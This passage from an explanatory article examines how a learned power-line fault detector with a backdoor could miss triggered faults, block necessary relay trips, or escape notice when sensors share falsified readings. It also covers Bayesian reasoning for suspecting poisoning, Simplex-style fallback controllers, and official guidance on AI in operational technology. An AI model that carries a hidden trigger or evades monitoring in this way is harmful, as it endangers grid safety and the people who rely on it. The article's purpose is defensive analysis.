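Protection also fails repeatedly in the same place for innocent reasons. Misoperations in NERC's northeastern region rose from 145 in 2023 to 191 in 2024, and NERC attributes part of the increase to repeat failures of equipment whose owners had not yet finished correcting the problem.

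Misoperations can make a disturbance worse. They played a part in 34 of the 60 transmission-related events that NERC analysed for 2024. NERC's protection specialists are preparing a more detailed annual analysis, and the first edition, due by the end of 2026, will concentrate on incorrect settings and relay failures. They are also considering a new reporting form for early 2028, with more detail and fewer optional fields, according to Ndusorouwa's *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG* (2026). If the form recorded the conditions at the time of each failure, analysts could more easily find failures that happened under the same condition.

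### If the detector can block the relay

In the invented case, the learned detector's mistake did no harm because the detector had no control over tripping. If the relay could trip only when the model also detected a fault, a backdoored model could prevent a necessary trip. A utility might still want this arrangement to reduce unnecessary trips, which are the most common kind of misoperation.

Suppose an ordinary relay misses two short circuits in 100, and a backdoored detector misses every short circuit when the trigger is present. The table compares three ways of combining the devices, assuming that the relays' errors are independent.

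| Arrangement | Triggered short circuits missed, out of 100 | Effect of a false alarm from the detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Either the relay or the detector can trip the line | 2 | The line trips |
| Both must agree | 100 | The line stays in service |
| Any two of three devices must agree: two relays and the detector | About 4 | The line stays in service unless a relay also makes a mistake |

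The two-of-three arrangement prevents the detector from tripping the line by itself or overruling both relays. It requires an additional relay, and it works less well if the relays tend to make the same mistakes.

When the detector blocks a necessary trip, remote backup will probably clear the fault, but later and with more lines out of service. The failure would then count as a misoperation and be hard to overlook, so a harmful miss is more likely to be investigated than one the local relay covered.

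### If the devices share measurements

Shared measurements matter less if the readings are accurate and only the model's output is wrong. Even if the distance relay and the detector had used the same current transformer at 2:14, the relay would still have calculated 12 ohms and tripped.

Sharing readings between the detector and the backup relay matters much more if someone has falsified the readings or a sensor has failed. If the false values reach both devices, the relay may make the same mistake as the detector. If the fault recorder also uses them, it will record the event incorrectly, and rerunning the detector on that record will reproduce the mistake without revealing it. People can then mistake the agreement between the two devices for good evidence that nothing happened, much as fast16 could produce the same false result on several computers at one site.

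A recording from the other end of the line is a useful check because it comes from separate sensors. If the relay there recorded a large current flowing towards a fault while the local recording shows ordinary load, at least one recording must be wrong.

### If only the detector can sense the fault

Ordinary relays do not respond to a fault as faint as a branch leaning on a wire. The fault recorder may not save anything either, because no reading crosses its limit. If the learned detector reports "normal", the breaker stays closed, nobody starts a review, and there may be no recording to replay.

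The first sign of the fault might be a customer's phone call, a scorched branch or a fire. Engineers would then know roughly where the fault was but perhaps not when it began, and they would have no waveform of what the detector had received. A recorder that kept all its samples for several weeks would help if its sensors were precise enough to register such a small current.

Another instrument that responds to something other than current could check the detector, as the sudden-pressure relay does for a transformer. On an overhead line, a camera or a patrol could do this, though neither works as quickly or as continuously as a relay. A crew that finds a burnt branch has strong evidence of a fault that the detector should have reported. Otherwise, the utility could install a second detector trained by someone else on different data. Agreement between the two detectors would be stronger evidence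 if they also had separate sensors.

### From a missed fault to a suspected backdoor

Comparing a detector with a relay can show that the detector missed a fault, but not why. The difference is easiest to see with numbers, all of them invented. Let *B* mean that the detector has a backdoor and *E* be the evidence. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a backdoor once the evidence is known:

P(B|E) = P(E|B) P(B) / [P(E|B) P(B) + P(E|not B) P(not B)]

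Suppose one detector in 1,000 has a backdoor. A faint fault occurs, which a backdoored detector is certain to miss and a clean one has a 50% chance of missing. The detector misses it:

P(B|E) = (1 × 0.001) / (1 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 0.002

The probability that the detector is backdoored has doubled, but only to about 0.2%. Out of 1,000 such detectors, the single backdoored one would miss the fault, and so would about 500 clean ones. The engineers now know that this detector can miss a faint fault, but they have learned almost nothing about whether anyone sabotaged it.

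A miss is stronger evidence of a backdoor when the fault was easy to detect. If only 1% of clean detectors would have missed it, the same calculation gives about a 9% chance of a backdoor. The short circuit at 2:14 might be such a case, though the engineers would need to count misses from wiring errors and software crashes in that 1%.

Suppose instead that the engineers collect many recordings and find that the detector repeatedly misses faults under one recorded condition, while detecting similar faults without it. Let 90% of backdoored detectors show such a pattern and 1% of clean ones. Starting again from one in 1,000:

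P(B|E) = (0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.083

The probability of a backdoor is now about 8%. Among 100,000 detectors, 90 of the 100 with backdoors would show the pattern, along with 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. This figure replaces the earlier 0.2%. Combining the two as separate evidence could count the first miss twice, because the repeated misses may include it.

The 8% depends heavily on the assumption that clean detectors rarely show such a pattern. A clean model can be consistently bad at one kind of fault because its training data contained few examples. If 10% of clean detectors had a weakness like this, the probability of a backdoor would be only about 0.9%. A pattern tied to a condition that makes the fault harder to sense, such as high resistance, has an obvious innocent explanation. A pattern tied to a condition that has no physical reason to affect the answer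 is more suspicious, although clean models can also learn meaningless associations from their training data.

Searching through many conditions also makes false patterns more likely. If engineers check 20 unrelated conditions, and each has a 1% chance of appearing to matter in a clean detector, about 18% of clean detectors will show at least one false pattern. Finding a pattern among the 20 would therefore raise the probability of a backdoor to only about 0.5%. To guard against this, the engineers can test the most suspicious condition on recordings they have not yet examined.

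A utility can remove a faulty detector without first identifying a backdoor. A detector that repeatedly misses faults under one condition is unfit to protect a line under that condition, whatever the cause, and removing it may weaken protection very little if an ordinary relay is already in place. The cause matters more when engineers decide what to do next. If they assume that the training data had too few examples of such faults, they might send the recording of a missed fault to the maker, which could add it to the data and retrain the model. The retrained model might then detect that fault but keep the backdoor. If they suspect poisoning, they would also need to find out who supplied the data and which other models used it.

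### A trusted controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture is an established way for engineers in aviation and robotics to use a controller they can't fully trust. A high-performance controller normally runs the machine, while a monitor checks for danger and can switch to a simpler, safer controller. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that the design originally let engineers test complex new controllers on safety-critical equipment, and applies it to systems that use deep learning.

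Auto GCAS, an aircraft system that prevents collisions with the ground, works on a similar principle. If a crash is imminent, its backup controller rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, a manoeuvre its designers chose in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses Auto GCAS to explain how a verified backup can make up for a main controller that nobody has fully verified.

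The usual design requires engineers to prove beforehand that the backup controller is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that checks during operation can replace that proof. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft. The networks occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the surrounding system provably prevented collisions. The method doesn't require knowing how either controller works internally, so it could in principle block a harmful command from a backdoored network as well as an accidental error.

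Researchers also disagree on what should happen after control switches to the backup. In the traditional design, the backup stays in control permanently. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, instead return control to the neural network and retrain it during operation to make it safer. They applied this to a ground rover avoiding obstacles and to an artificial pancreas. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also allows a return once the system is safe and stable. For a detector that might have a backdoor, the traditional rule looks wiser. The line is back to normal within a second of a missed fault, but that doesn't show that the detector will catch the next one, and retraining on new field data gives an attacker another chance to poison it.

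The Simplex approach does not fit a protective relay well. An aircraft approaches the ground over several seconds, so the monitor can act before the aircraft gets too close. Lightning can strike a power line without warning, so a monitor would have to recognise the fault after it began, and a monitor that could do this reliably would already be a good relay. There is also no single action that is always safe, because a false trip and a missed fault can both do harm.

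The nearest equivalent is to let the learned detector add trips but never block the ordinary relay from tripping. For faults the relay can sense, a backdoored detector then can't make protection less dependable than the relay alone, though it can still raise false alarms. No trusted relay can sense a branch leaning on a wire, so this arrangement offers no protection if the detector misses that fault.

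Interest in such fallbacks has grown partly because testing and verification have limits. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda from October 2026, argues that checks before deployment cannot guarantee that a learned system will meet only situations its designers anticipated. It proposes a Simplex-style layer that uses the results of those checks while the system runs. None of these Simplex studies tested a backdoored fault detector on a power line.

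### Official guidance

On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the equipment that monitors or controls physical processes. The guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), co-written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists data poisoning among the dangers. It advises owners to consider whether an established technology would meet their needs before choosing AI.

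Several of its recommendations would have helped the engineers in the invented case. Owners should log the inputs and outputs of AI components, which would show what the detector received at 2:14 and what it put out. Staff should learn to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration sensors or their own senses. Owners should also understand the ratio of false alarms to true ones. As the calculation above shows, most of the detectors flagged by even a good test for a rare backdoor will be clean.

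The agencies want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to ordinary automation or manual control, and suggest reverting when the AI system's performance falls below a set limit. That works for a model that gradually becomes less accurate, but a backdoored detector may perform perfectly until the fault it was meant to miss occurs. A conventional relay would have to be running already, because there is no time to switch to it after the detector's first mistake.

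One of the main safeguards in the guidance from CISA and its partners is to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision. This does not fit a relay, because a person can approve a repair or review a suspicious recording but cannot approve a trip that has to happen in a twentieth of a second. The agencies also say that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". A fault detector is usually a far smaller and more specialised model, so this warning does not settle whether it should be allowed to open a breaker. Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies accept small predictive models in local controllers for tasks such as detecting anomalies.

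Its advice on suppliers may be more useful. It recommends contracts that require vendors to explain how their products use AI and where the models come from, and to tell customers if they discover that a model can act improperly. Owners should be able to turn AI features off. Suppose 200 substations use the same detector and each sees one fault a year. No single substation could find a pattern quickly, but a supplier that collected all the recordings would have 200 faults to compare within a year.

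NERC has not yet published its own guidance on the subject. Ndusorouwa reported in July 2026 that a small group of NERC protection specialists was starting a short paper on using AI in protection systems. The group was still brainstorming possible uses at its June meeting. It had also discussed research into an AI tool that reads substation diagrams and develops relay settings. If such a tool wrote the settings for both the main and backup relays, one error or backdoor in the tool could affect both, even if neither relay contained a learned model.
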